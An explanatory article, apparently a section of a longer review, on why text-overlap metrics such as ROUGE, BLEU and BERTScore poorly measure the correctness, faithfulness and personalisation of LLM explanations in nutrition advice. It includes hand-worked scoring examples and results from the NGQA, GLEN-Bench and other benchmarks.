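# Evaluating LLM explanations in health and nutrition advice: text-overlap metrics, faithfulness and personalisation

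## What a good explanation of health advice must do

People now ask language models whether a particular food, diet or treatment suits them. The models usually reply with a verdict (yes, no, or only in small amounts) and an explanation, or rationale, that gives the reason for it. To tell good explanations from bad ones, developers and researchers often use a quick method: they score how closely each explanation resembles a reference text, an answer prepared beforehand. We need to define what makes an explanation good before we can judge whether such a score shows that it is true, or right for the person who asked.

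*NGQA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of nutrition questions that draws on US national health surveys, gives as a hard case a person with hypertension (high blood pressure) and diabetes who asks about a dish that is low in sodium but high in sugar. Hypertension calls for low sodium, and diabetes for low sugar and low carbohydrate. The benchmark tags a food "low sodium" if it has no more than 120 milligrams of sodium per 100 grams, and the threshold for "high sugar" is 22.5 grams of sugar per 100 grams. If 100 grams of the dish contained 100 milligrams of sodium and 25 grams of sugar, a good reply might be: "No. It is low in salt, which helps your blood pressure, but a quarter of it is sugar, which is too much for someone with diabetes."

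### Five qualities of one answer

That reply can succeed or fail in five separate ways, and a checker needs different material for each.

| Quality | The question | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Are the verdict and the stated reasons true and clinically sound? | Nutritional and medical knowledge |
| Source faithfulness | Does the supplied or cited evidence support each claim? | The evidence: a food database, patient record or guideline |
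| Model faithfulness | Does the explanation report what actually led the model to its verdict? | The model's behaviour, or its internal workings |
| Plausibility | Does the explanation convince a reader? | Readers |
| Personalisation | Do the advice and its reasons depend correctly on the facts about this person? | The person's profile |

A verdict can match a benchmark's answer key and still be unsound advice. NGQA answers "yes" if more of a dish's tags match the person's conditions than contradict them. A dish with one match (sodium) and one contradiction (sugar) gets a "no". But if the dish also has 45 grams of carbohydrate per 100 grams, it falls under the benchmark's 55-gram limit for "low carb", and the count becomes two to one in its favour. The written rule then approves the dish for a person with diabetes, even though it is one quarter sugar. Zhang and colleagues concede that real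 dietary decisions involve trade-offs that a count cannot capture.

The good reply could be true in every part and still come from a model that refuses nearly any food once a disease comes up. The sugar would then have had no influence on the verdict, and the explanation would be correct but lack model faithfulness. The person would find this out when the model also refused a dish with little sugar. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, showed this kind of reluctance on the conflicting cases in NGQA. Working from a plain list of the relevant facts, it approved only about 6% of the foods that the answer key counts as suitable. The test required only a yes or no, so it doesn't show what reasons the model would have given. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) reproduces a definition by the researcher Camburu, in which faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the model's decision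 process. This is different from whether the explanation argues soundly for the right answer.

A claim can be faithful to its source but incorrect, or correct but unsupported by its source. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) test faithfulness by putting "According to the source" in front of a claim and asking whether an ordinary reader would affirm the result. "According to the database, the dish contains 25 grams of sugar per 100 grams" passes if the entry gives that figure, even if the entry describes an old recipe and the cook has since doubled the syrup. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the quality of the source to other measures.

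*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of the opposite case, a true claim without support. A model summarising a news article about a London mayoral election added the year, 2016, which was correct but not in the article. Maynez and colleagues would accept such additions, but they found that more than 90% of the material that summarisers of the time added from outside the article was wrong. An unsupported claim is a warning sign, so a checker still has to find out whether it is true.

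A claim can be fully supported and still be irrelevant to the person receiving the advice. In an example from NGQA, a model assesses a beef and cheese taco for a user who is obese and recovering from opioid misuse. The model focused on the taco's high sodium and cholesterol, but Zhang and colleagues say this user needed low carbohydrate and high protein. They call the error "contextual hallucination", although the model invented nothing. However, a table in their appendix lists low sodium among the needs of people with opioid misuse. Cholesterol is the better example of an irrelevant concern, because the table doesn't link it to either of the user's conditions. Judgements about relevance depend on a prior list of what matters for whom, and such lists can be inconsistent.

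An explanation can also fail at personalisation by leaving out something that matters to the person. "Yes, it has only 100 milligrams of sodium per 100 grams, so it is fine for your blood pressure" gives our person a true, supported and relevant reason but ignores their diabetes.

An explanation can also be convincing but false: "Yes. Because the dish is low in sodium, your body absorbs its sugar slowly, so it will not disturb your glucose." This is fluent, mentions both conditions and appears to give a mechanism, but it is wrong. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is, regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation is faithful. The distinction matters more than usual in health advice because persuasion is part of the purpose. In *GLEN-Bench*, a later nutrition benchmark with similar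 tags, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) want explanations that build trust and improve adherence. But a person who follows the false advice about sugar is worse off than one who ignores it.

Readers cannot judge for themselves whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge this would not need the explanation. Human ratings of an explanation therefore measure plausibility, even when the rating form asks about faithfulness. Better user decisions are also weak evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in the input when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, but the highlights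 would never reflect the model's reasoning.

The literature uses these terms inconsistently, especially "faithfulness". *HELM* (Mehta, 2026), a framework for evaluating recommender systems, sensibly has experts rate personalisation and faithfulness separately. But it defines faithfulness as an accurate reflection of the rationale for the recommendation, then checks it automatically by comparing claims with item data, such as a restaurant's cuisine and price range. That check can establish source faithfulness, but not why the system picked the restaurant. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis, considers utility alongside faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation has utility if it helps people reach their goal, such as making a better decision. Only a study with users can measure this, because it depends on what happens to them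 after they receive the explanation.

### Comparison with a reference, or direct examination

Reference-based evaluation, one of two ways to score an explanation, compares the model's text with a reference text. ROUGE and BLEU count shared word sequences, while BERTScore compares embeddings, the numerical representations that a language model assigns to words in context. Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) state in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* that all such scores rest on the assumption that the more similar a text is to the reference, the better it is.

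In NGQA, the reference comes from a template that gives the "yes" or "no" produced by the tag count and then lists the relevant tags, as in "Yes, because the food is low in calories and high in protein." If the reference for our dish were "No, because the food is high in sugar," the false sentence "No, because the food is low in sugar" would share seven of its eight words. "That much sweetness would push up your blood glucose" is a better reason but would share none. *On Faithfulness and Coherence of Language Explanations for Recommendation Systems* (Xie, McAuley and Majumder, 2022) makes the same point with a hotel review, where changing "great service" to "great cookies" completely changes the reason for the rating but keeps the overlap high.

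A reference explanation can stand in for correctness to the extent that it is correct and covers the acceptable answers, and for personalisation if its writer had the person receiving the advice in mind. It carries no information about model faithfulness, because its writer did not look at the model. Two models that reach "no" in quite different ways but print the same sentence therefore get the same score.

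Direct examination tests the property itself instead of the explanation's resemblance to a reference text. A dietitian reads the explanation and decides whether it is sound, an annotator applies the "according to the source" test to each claim, or an experimenter changes the input and checks whether the verdict changes as the explanation implies. This takes time and expertise, so developers often have a second language model do the grading. The two approaches are not fully separate, since a human or machine grader may have a reference text while applying their own criteria.

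A study that reports "correctness" may have measured either factual accuracy or resemblance to a reference text. *LExT* (Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues, 2025), a framework for medical explanations, describes correctness as factual accuracy but first computes it as the similarity between the embeddings of the explanation and of an expert's text. On this measure, an empty explanation scored 0.31, and "If you were a chatbot, how would you respond?" scored 0.46 against a sentence about morphine. To correct this, Shailya and colleagues multiplied the similarity by a weight for shared medical terms, which reduces the score of irrelevant text to zero. The weighted score still measures resemblance, and the false explanation about slow sugar absorption would share many medical terms with a good one.

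### Rank correlation and kappa

An automatic score can replace expert judgement only if researchers show that the two agree. They usually do this with a rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how similarly two scores rank the same items.

If an expert ranks four explanations A, B, C, D from best to worst and a metric ranks them B, A, D, C, the two orders agree on four of the six pairs (A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D) and disagree on two (A and B, C and D). Kendall's tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total number of pairs, which gives (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33 here. Spearman's rho uses the difference between each item's two ranks. Every item is one place off, so the squared differences sum to 4. For n items without ties, rho is 1 − 6 × (sum of squares)/(n(n² − 1)), which gives 1 − 24/60 = 0.60. Both values come from the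 same rankings, so a rho of 0.60 from one study and a tau of 0.33 from another may describe equally good metrics.

A correlation of 1 is also not a realistic target. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) compares how grading criteria from different clinicians rank the same AI-written clinical notes. Across seven experiments, the median tau between two clinicians was between 0.38 and 0.57. Correlations also depend on which items are chosen. *CTest-Metric* (2026) reports Spearman correlations between metrics and experts for 175 CT scan reports, all selected because the metrics disagreed about them, which is a harsher test than a random sample.

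Experts also have to agree among themselves, and raw agreement can overstate how well they do because some of it is due to chance. Kappa corrects for this by dividing observed agreement minus expected chance agreement by one minus expected chance agreement. In *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*, Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025) had three medical students grade 2,800 AI answers to patients' questions about their hospital stays. Pairs of graders agreed 76.5% of the time on whether an answer used evidence from the patient's record. But 82.6% of all labels were "yes", 10.0% "no" and 7.3% "refutes", so graders who chose labels at random in those proportions would agree at a rate of 0.826² + 0.100² + 0.073², or about 0.70. Kappa is therefore (0.765 − 0.698)/(1 − 0.698), or about 0.22.

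The same graders agreed less often, 58.1% of the time, on whether the answer addressed the question, but their kappa was higher, at 0.35. The labels for this item were more evenly spread, so chance would have produced only about 36% agreement. A low kappa can therefore mean careless graders, vague criteria, or a set of answers that nearly all deserve the same label.

### Ranking systems and judging single answers

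Researchers can calculate a rank correlation over systems, with one average score for each, or over individual answers. The results often differ widely. In machine translation, according to Wei (2019), in *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation*, BLEU correlates with human judgement above 0.9 when the items are whole systems translating into English and below 0.5 when they are single segments, roughly sentences. (These figures are Pearson correlations, which use the raw scores instead of the ranks.)

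Most of the gap comes from averaging. Suppose system A's explanations are truly 5 points better than system B's on a 100-point scale, and a metric scores each explanation with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 20 points. With one explanation from each system, the metric scores A higher about 57% of the time, barely better than chance. With the average of 100 explanations from each, the typical error shrinks from 20 points to 2, and the metric scores A higher about 96% of the time, although it is no more accurate on any single explanation.

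Wei's examples show how large individual errors can be. A translation that left a person's name in Chinese characters and got only the word "wrote" right scored 0.707 on sentence-level BLEU, though human raters put it far below average. A good paraphrase about two factories whose closure would cut demand for electricity scored 0.066.

Averaging removes only random errors. If a metric always marks system A down by 10 points because A uses plainer words than the reference, averaging over a thousand explanations will not correct the error. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, describe metrics as biased but consistent and human raters as unbiased but noisy. In translation, they found that metrics picked the better of two systems more reliably than human raters when there were few human judgements or the systems were close in quality.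 This supports using automatic scores to choose between systems. Soni and Demner-Fushman, who compared 28 systems on 100 patient cases, likewise consider automatic metrics more reliable for ranking systems than for judging single answers, such as the one the person with diabetes receives about a dish.

Testing a metric at "answer level" can mean pooling answers for all patients or comparing only answers about the same case. *RadEval* (2025) compares metrics with the number of errors that radiologists found in candidate reports. When the analysis pooled reports on all patients, BLEU and BERTScore showed no significant relation to the count of significant errors. When it compared only candidate reports on the same study, both tracked the errors. A likely reason is that some references are easier to match than others, so the difference between a score of 0.6 for one patient and 0.5 for another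 may reflect the references more than the reports. A developer might want to use a fixed pass mark to block bad explanations before anyone reads them, but this requires a metric that is valid when answers for all patients are pooled.

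## What ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore compute

All three metrics come from outside health. Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM published BLEU in 2002 to give developers of translation systems a quick check on their changes. Chin-Yew Lin published ROUGE in 2004 for summaries. BERTScore appeared as a preprint in 2019 and a conference paper in 2020, and its designers tested it on translations and image captions. In these tasks, the system and the writer of the reference start from the same sentence, article or picture, which limits how much a good output can differ from the reference. A good explanation of why a food suits somebody can differ much more.

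Medical researchers also use these scores. *Natural Language Generation in Healthcare* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 113 studies from 2018 to 2024. ROUGE was used in 74 of them, BLEU in 60 and BERTScore in 20, and 36 had people rate the text on a scale. Some relied on ROUGE or BLEU alone.

### BLEU: how much of the candidate is in the reference

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. "Low in calories" is a 3-gram, and it contains the 2-grams "low in" and "in calories". BLEU starts from precision, the share of n-grams in the candidate (the text under test) that also occur in the reference. Each occurrence of an n-gram in the reference can be matched only once. If the reference contains "protein" once, the candidate "protein protein protein" has one match out of three.

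The usual version, BLEU-4, takes the precision for single words, 2-grams, 3-grams and 4-grams, which we can call p1 to p4, and combines them in a geometric mean:

BLEU-4 = BP × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

BP is the brevity penalty. Precision alone would favour very short candidates, because a system that outputs only the words most likely to match the reference makes few mistakes. For a candidate of c words and a reference of r words, BP is 1 when c is at least r, and e^(1 − r/c) when c is smaller. A six-word candidate with a twelve-word reference has its score multiplied by e^(−1), or about 0.37.

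The geometric mean is zero if any of the four precisions is zero, so a sentence that shares no 4-gram with the reference scores 0 whatever else it gets right. This matters a great deal for single explanations but little in BLEU's original use, which adds up the matches over a whole test set before dividing. Sentence-level versions of BLEU therefore use smoothing, for example by adding one to the match count and to the total for each n-gram length above one.

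### ROUGE: how much of the reference is in the candidate

Lin wanted to know whether a summary covered the content of the reference, so ROUGE emphasises recall. ROUGE-1 recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the candidate, and ROUGE-2 recall is the same share for 2-grams. Many studies now report F1 instead, which balances recall (R) against precision (P):

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

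ROUGE F1 is twice the number of matching n-grams divided by the total number of n-grams in both texts. A long answer that contains the whole reference followed by extra text has perfect recall but a lower F1. Two studies that both report "ROUGE-1" may therefore have computed different scores, one using recall and the other F1.

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence instead of n-grams of a fixed length. This subsequence is the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing its length by the length of the reference gives recall, and dividing it by the length of the candidate gives precision.

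### Four candidates scored by hand

Take as the reference a sentence in the template style of the nutrition benchmark NGQA: "Yes, because the food is low in calories and high in protein." Assume that it is true and that the food does suit the person. Without punctuation and capitals it has 12 words, and so eleven 2-grams, ten 3-grams and nine 4-grams. The candidates are:

- (a) "No, because the food is low in calories and high in protein."
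- (b) "Yes, because the food is high in calories and low in protein."
- (c) "This suits you: it has few calories and plenty of protein."
- (d) "Yes, because the dish is low in calories and high in protein."

Candidate (a) reverses the verdict, (b) reverses both facts, (c) is an accurate paraphrase, and (d) changes only "food" to "dish". The counts below show the number of matches out of each candidate's total.

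| Candidate | Words | 2-grams | 3-grams | 4-grams | Longest common subsequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) "No" for "Yes" | 11/12 | 10/11 | 9/10 | 8/9 | 11 words |
| (b) "high" and "low" exchanged | 12/12 | 9/11 | 4/10 | 2/9 | 10 words |
| (c) paraphrase | 3/11 | 1/10 | 0/9 | 0/8 | 3 words |
| (d) "dish" for "food" | 11/12 | 9/11 | 7/10 | 5/9 | 11 words |

The scores follow from these counts, with ROUGE as F1 and BLEU without smoothing.

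| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) "No" for "Yes" | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| (b) "high" and "low" exchanged | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| (c) paraphrase | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0 |
| (d) "dish" for "food" | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.73 |

For (a), the product of the four precisions is 11/12 × 10/11 × 9/10 × 8/9 = 8/12, and its fourth root is 0.90. For (b), every word of the reference is present, so ROUGE-1 is perfect. Only two 2-grams are wrong ("is high" and "and low"), but each misplaced word affects more of the 3-grams and 4-grams, so BLEU-4 drops to the fourth root of 0.073, or 0.52.

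The paraphrase shares only "calories", "and" and "protein" with the reference. Its precision is 3/11 and its recall is 3/12, so its ROUGE-1 is 6/23, or 0.26. Its BLEU-4 is zero even before the brevity penalty, which would take off 9% because the paraphrase is one word shorter than the reference. Add-one smoothing raises BLEU-4 to 0.14, far below the smoothed scores of 0.91 for (a) and 0.58 for (b). The paraphrase is the only true answer that is fully reworded, and it ranks last on every metric in the table.

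Changing "food" to "dish" is harmless, yet it lowers BLEU more than changing "Yes" to "No" (compare (a) and (d)). This is because a word in the middle of a sentence belongs to up to four 4-grams, but the first word belongs to only one. When a template opens with the verdict, a wrong verdict is therefore among the one-word errors that lower BLEU least.

### BERTScore: matching by meaning

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed BERTScore to recognise paraphrases that word-overlap metrics score too low. In their example, the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU gives a higher score to "people like visiting places abroad", which shares two words with the reference, than to "consumers prefer imported cars", which has the same meaning but shares only one.

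BERTScore is also meant to detect distant changes in word order, such as "A because B" becoming "B because A". This matters for explanations, which consist largely of such clauses. "You feel dizzy because you skip meals" and "You skip meals because you feel dizzy" reverse cause and effect, but they share all seven words and five of six 2-grams.

BERTScore replaces exact matching with a comparison of embeddings, in four steps.

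1. A language model such as BERT, released by Google in 2018, reads each text and assigns a vector to every token (a word or a piece of a word). The vector depends on the surrounding words, so "low" in "low in calories" differs somewhat from "low" in "a low wall".
2. The program computes the cosine similarity of every candidate token with every reference token. The cosine is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed.
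3. Each reference token takes its most similar candidate token, and the average of these best similarities is recall. Each candidate token likewise takes its most similar reference token, and that average is precision.
4. F1 combines the two as in ROUGE.

The matching is called greedy because it pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text, even if that token is already paired with another. In (c), "few" can now match "low" if their vectors are close, and "plenty" can match "high" in the same way. In translation, BERTScore agreed more closely with human judgements than BLEU did. On single sentences translated from Czech into English, Kendall's tau with human judgements was 0.233 for BLEU and 0.404 for BERTScore's F1. For sentences translated from German, it was 0.415 and 0.550.

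How well BERTScore agrees with human judgement can depend heavily on whether precision, recall or F1 is used. When Zhang and colleagues compared the scores with human judgements of 12 image-captioning systems, the Pearson correlation was 0.888 for recall, 0.322 for F1 and −0.105 for precision. Studies that report a BERTScore without saying which of the three they used therefore omit important information.

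By default, BERTScore counts every token equally. It can also give rare words more weight using inverse document frequency (idf), which is −log of the share of reference texts that contain the word. Zhang and colleagues found that this weighting helped with image captions but made little consistent difference in translation.

BERTScore's inverse document frequency weighting could be a problem for templated health explanations. Suppose half the references in a test set begin with "Yes" and one in twenty mentions protein. The weights are then −log 0.5 = 0.69 for "yes" and −log 0.05 = 3.0 for "protein", so the nutrient counts more than four times as much as the verdict. "Low" and "high", which most references in such a set would contain, would count even less than "yes".

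Cosines can range from −1 to 1, but BERTScores fall in a narrow band near the top. According to the developers' note *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*, scores are often between 0.85 and 0.95 with the large version of RoBERTa, the model that Zhang and colleagues recommend for English. They suspect the cause is the geometry of the embeddings, in which vectors for quite different words still point in broadly similar directions. Greedy matching also raises scores, because it uses only the highest similarity for each token.

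To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues averaged the BERTScores of a million pairs of random sentences from the web to get a baseline, b, and rescaled each score as (score − b)/(1 − b). Unrelated sentences then score 0 on average, and identical texts still score 1. In an example on PyPI, the site that distributes the software, an F1 of 0.959 becomes 0.759 after rescaling, so b, the average raw score for unrelated English sentences, must be about 0.83. With that baseline, a raw score of 0.90, which looks excellent, rescales to 0.41.

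Rescaling is linear, so it never changes the order of two candidates. It makes the scores easier to read but no more accurate, and a raw score from one study can't be compared with a rescaled score from another.

### Negation, antonyms and exchanged words

Embeddings should help with (c), but (a) and (b) are harder. In (b), the candidate contains exactly the same words as the reference. If each word always had the same vector, every token would match perfectly and BERTScore would be 1. The score can drop only because a word's vector depends on its context, so "high" next to "calories" differs from "high" next to "protein".

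Zhang and colleagues tested whether the metrics detect exchanged words, using sentence pairs such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". They measured how often each metric scores a true paraphrase higher than a false one, which guessing would do at a rate of 0.5. BLEU reached 0.527, ROUGE-L 0.536 and BERTScore 0.685, so BERTScore does detect exchanged words but gets nearly a third of the comparisons wrong. On ordinary question pairs the three were much closer, at 0.707, 0.740 and 0.761. A BERT classifier trained on pairs with exchanged words reached 0.831 on such pairs, which suggests that BERT can capture much of the relevant information and that BERTScore loses some of it by averaging best matches.

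Antonyms cause trouble because models learn a word's vector from the words around it, and antonyms appear in similar contexts. "Low" and "high", for example, both appear before "in protein". Saadany and Orăsan (2021), in *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore*, tested this by altering 100 restaurant reviews by hand. When they changed "best" to "worst" in a sentence about pizza, BERTScore fell from 1 to 0.86 and BLEU from 1 to 0.73. When they instead changed "crusted" to "layer", which leaves the praise intact, the scores were 0.90 and 0.76. The harmless change therefore scored higher on both metrics, but only by 0.04 and 0.03. Across all the reviews, the average gap between reversing the sentiment and making a harmless change was at most 3 points out of 100 on any metric they tried.

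They also scored machine translations of real tweets, and BERTScore did better on these. For tweets originally written in English, its average score fell steadily as the number of sentiment errors rose. But individual scores were still unreliable. A translation that turned "happiness" into "anger" scored 0.89, while another that correctly conveyed its tweet's sentiment in different words scored 0.52.

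Problems with negation have been documented for longer. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) describes an experiment in which BERT had to complete statements about what category a thing belongs to. It gave the same category whether or not the statement contained "not", as if it had completed both "A carrot is a ..." and "A carrot is not a ..." with "vegetable". The paper also reviews tests by other researchers, who found that BERTScore and similar metrics still give high scores to negated sentences, although they give lower scores to sentences damaged in other ways.

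BLEURT, a related metric trained on human ratings of translations, has the same weakness. One version, BLEURT-20, gave a score of 0.67 out of 1 to a paraphrase that negated the reference. In a table of score drops by type of error, BLEURT-20 scores fell by 0.81 for an unrelated translation, 0.15 for a negation, 0.09 for an antonym, 0.05 for a wrong number and 0.03 for a missing final full stop. Because it penalises a wrong number barely more than a missing full stop, BLEURT-20 is poorly suited to checking advice about grams of sugar.

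Anschütz and colleagues then trained a small version of BLEURT on tens of thousands of sentence pairs, labelling negated pairs 0 and faithful paraphrases 1. The resulting metric's score, NegBLEURT, drops by 0.93 for a negation and 0.38 for an antonym. But it drops by only 0.09 for a wrong number, and a misspelling now lowers it by 0.28, compared with 0.06 for BLEURT-20. Training can evidently fix an error that developers have anticipated, but each new kind of error needs its own examples.

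Hanna and Bojar (2021) found a similar pattern in German-to-English translation in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*. They checked whether a metric scored a second good translation above every bad one. BERTScore did so in 75.5% of cases and BLEU in 36.2%. On ambiguous words, where a mistake usually produces an obviously wrong content word, BERTScore was right every time, though the test set was small. On difficult function words (small grammatical words), it was right only 42.9% of the time. It failed most often when the bad translation was worded much like the reference. This is close to (a), where one short word is wrong and everything else is identical. None of these experiments changed a "Yes" to a "No" at the start of health advice, so the exact penalty remains to be measured, but they give no reason to expect it to match the seriousness of the error.

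### From overlap to quality: four premises

A high score is evidence of a good explanation only if four things hold:

1. The reference is right and complete.
2. Good explanations resemble it.
3. Bad explanations do not.
4. The metric weighs differences as they matter for health.

The worked example assumed the first premise, which can easily be false. In the previous section, a dish that was one quarter sugar qualified as suitable for a person with diabetes under a count of nutrition tags. A reference written from that count would begin with "Yes", and a model that sensibly advised against the dish would lose points.

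The problem is worse when a language model writes the references. In *The Oracle and The Prism*, Zhang (2025) used FLAN-T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, to write "golden" explanations for film recommendations. One of them stated that *Back to the Future* was influenced by *The Phantom Menace*, a film released 14 years later. When the same model repeated this false claim in slightly different words, Zhang reports a ROUGE-L of 0.75, against 0.15 for a true explanation. Counting as in the example above gives 0.57 and 0.07, so the printed figures may be off, but the false explanation scores higher either way. Over the whole film test set, FLAN-T5-XXL had the highest ROUGE-L of the six systems compared, yet human raters gave it only 2.92 out of 5 for faithfulness to the user's history, against 4.12 for a much smaller model trained on its output. BERTScore, which is embedding-based, ranked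 the smaller model first, so it was less misleading here.

Candidate (c) fits the second premise poorly, because it is a good explanation that hardly resembles the reference. Embeddings and extra references both reduce this problem. If (c) were added to the reference set, it would score 1 on every metric that takes the best match. But (a) and (b) would keep their high scores.

Those two strain the third premise. Candidate (b) is the extreme case, a reversal of both facts with a perfect ROUGE-1. One could object that nobody should expect real models to produce such neat reversals, and that ordinary bad explanations differ from the reference in many ways at once. An experiment on medical imaging reports suggests that the problem doesn't depend on single words. Fu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *AgentsEval*, rewrote reports in two ways. One version kept the medical meaning but changed the wording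 heavily, and the other inverted or contradicted about 90% of the statements. These are the average scores out of 100:

| Reports | Version | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest CT, findings | True paraphrase | 8.0 | 49.4 | 89.2 |
| | About 90% false | 39.7 | 64.7 | 92.2 |
| Chest CT, impression | True paraphrase | 16.9 | 50.0 | 90.7 |
| | About 90% false | 22.8 | 43.8 | 90.0 |
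| Eye angiography | True paraphrase | 14.1 | 58.9 | 90.6 |
| | About 90% false | 31.6 | 68.5 | 92.3 |

All three metrics give the false version a higher score in the eye reports and in the radiology findings, where the radiologist describes what the scan shows. In the impression, the radiologist's conclusion, ROUGE-1 and BERTScore score the accurate version higher, BERTScore by less than a point. These are averages over 100 reports of each type, so a few unlucky cases can't explain the results. However, the false versions were deliberate edits of the reference, so their wording is closer to it than a model's would be if it wrote from scratch.

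When the wording otherwise stays fixed, the metrics give lower scores to text with more errors. In the CT findings, for example, BERTScore fell from 97.9 to 95.0 to 92.2 as Fu and colleagues made more of the statements false. Overlap is therefore most informative for models that always follow the reference's template, since only the words that carry the facts can differ. But a developer could then extract the verdict and the nutrients from each sentence and compare them directly, which would catch both (a) and (b).

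The fourth premise is hardest to defend for candidate (a). The verdict decides whether the person eats the food, but it is only one word in twelve for ROUGE-1, and it affects BLEU-4 less than the choice between "food" and "dish". Rarity weights cannot solve this, because a word's rarity in a test set is a poor guide to its importance to a patient. That importance also varies from person to person. Swapping "sodium" for "calcium" in an explanation might be a minor slip for one reader and a serious error for another with high blood pressure. BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore take only the candidate and the reference as input, so they penalise the swap equally for both readers unless each reader has a different reference.

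## What the scores show on nutrition benchmarks

Three nutrition benchmarks report both overlap scores and a more direct measure of quality for the same systems, so their tables show how the two are related. In NGQA (December 2024) and GLEN-Bench (January 2026), models judge whether a food suits a person and must answer in a fixed template. In IndoNutriQA (October 2026), they write free prose about hospital patients.

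### How NGQA builds its answer key

The people in NGQA took part in NHANES, a US government survey that combines interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests. Zhang and colleagues used data on adults from 2003 to 2020 and looked for four conditions: obesity, hypertension, diabetes and opioid misuse. They counted anyone with an opioid prescription of more than 90 days as misusing opioids, which includes some people who take the drugs as prescribed. Participants also reported special diets, such as a low-salt or high-protein diet. The foods come from a US Department of Agriculture database and are mostly mixed dishes, such as soups, pizzas and curries.

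Fixed thresholds determine each food's nutrition tags, and links mark which tags match or contradict a condition or diet. A language model checked these annotations for inconsistencies, and three experts in the field reviewed them.

The 13,802 questions come in three levels. In the 8,490 sparse questions, one of the food's tags is relevant to the person's health. In the 3,622 standard questions, several tags are relevant and the case is clear-cut. In the 1,690 complex questions, some tags match the person's needs and others conflict with them.

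NGQA gives the model each question in three separate prompts. One allows only "Yes" or "No", another asks for a list of the relevant tags, and the third asks for an explanation in the form "Yes, because the food is high in carb, low in protein, high in sugar", with no other words. This template has no room for the person's conditions, so the model can personalise the explanation only through its choice of nutrients. The model also receives the links between conditions and nutrients, such as the one between hypertension and high sodium, and is told not to use general knowledge. NGQA therefore tests how well a model selects from supplied facts more than what it knows about nutrition.

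The count of matches and contradictions that decides complex cases ignores severity and portion size. A dish with 210 milligrams of sodium per 100 grams and one with 1,500 both get the tag "high sodium", and each counts once. A soup with 110 milligrams per 100 grams gets the tag "low sodium", but a 500-gram bowl contains 550 milligrams, more than twice as much as 100 grams of the first dish.

The count unintentionally gives some nutrients more weight than others. It adds up links, so sodium counts twice for a person who has hypertension and also follows a low-salt diet. Carbohydrates have less influence because the 55-gram limit for "low carb" is generous. All nine dishes whose tags Zhang and colleagues print in their worked examples are tagged "low carb", including nachos, lasagne and custard pie, so a person with diabetes starts with a match for almost any cooked dish.

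The answer key is also not always consistent with its own rule. In one example, a person with diabetes who follows a low-carbohydrate, high-protein diet asks about black beans and brown rice. The prompt lists three matching links and one contradiction (too little protein), so the rule should give "yes", but the printed answer is "No".

### High explanation scores beside poor verdicts

The simplest method in NGQA, plain prompting, gives the model all the facts as a list. With GPT-4o-mini, Zhang and colleagues report these results:

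| Questions | Verdict F1 | Tag precision | Tag F1 | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.937 |
| Standard | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.962 |
| Complex | 0.12 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.960 |

On complex questions, the explanations reach a BERTScore of 0.96, but the F1 for the answer "yes" is only 0.12. Based on the published percentages, the model approved 39 of the 613 foods that the answer key counts as suitable, which is the approval rate of about 6% mentioned earlier. It also approved one food that it should have refused. Its accuracy was 66%, compared with 64% for answering "no" every time.

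The explanations score higher on complex questions than on sparse ones, although the verdicts are worse. The higher scores probably owe more to the number of relevant tags than to better reasoning. At every level, the model names nearly all the relevant tags, along with many irrelevant ones. About four in five of the tags it names are wrong when a food has one relevant tag, but most are correct when a food has several.

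The 0.12 and the 0.96 come from separate outputs. Nobody separately scored the "Yes" or "No" that opens each explanation, and some of these may be right even where the model's one-word verdict was wrong. The table can be used to compare methods, but not to establish that any particular explanation had both a high score and a wrong verdict.

However, BERTScore can barely change even when a method greatly improves the verdicts. Think-on-Graph (ToG), a method in which the model first discards facts that look irrelevant, raised GPT-4o-mini's verdict F1 on complex questions from 0.12 to 0.53, but BERTScore rose only from 0.960 to 0.964. A developer looking only at BERTScore would have thought the two methods equivalent.

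With GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, ToG had a verdict F1 of 0.71 on complex questions, while CoT-Zero, which tells the model to think step by step, had 0.05. Both had a ROUGE-1 of 0.63, so ROUGE-1 did not reflect the difference in verdict F1.

### Scoring the tags directly

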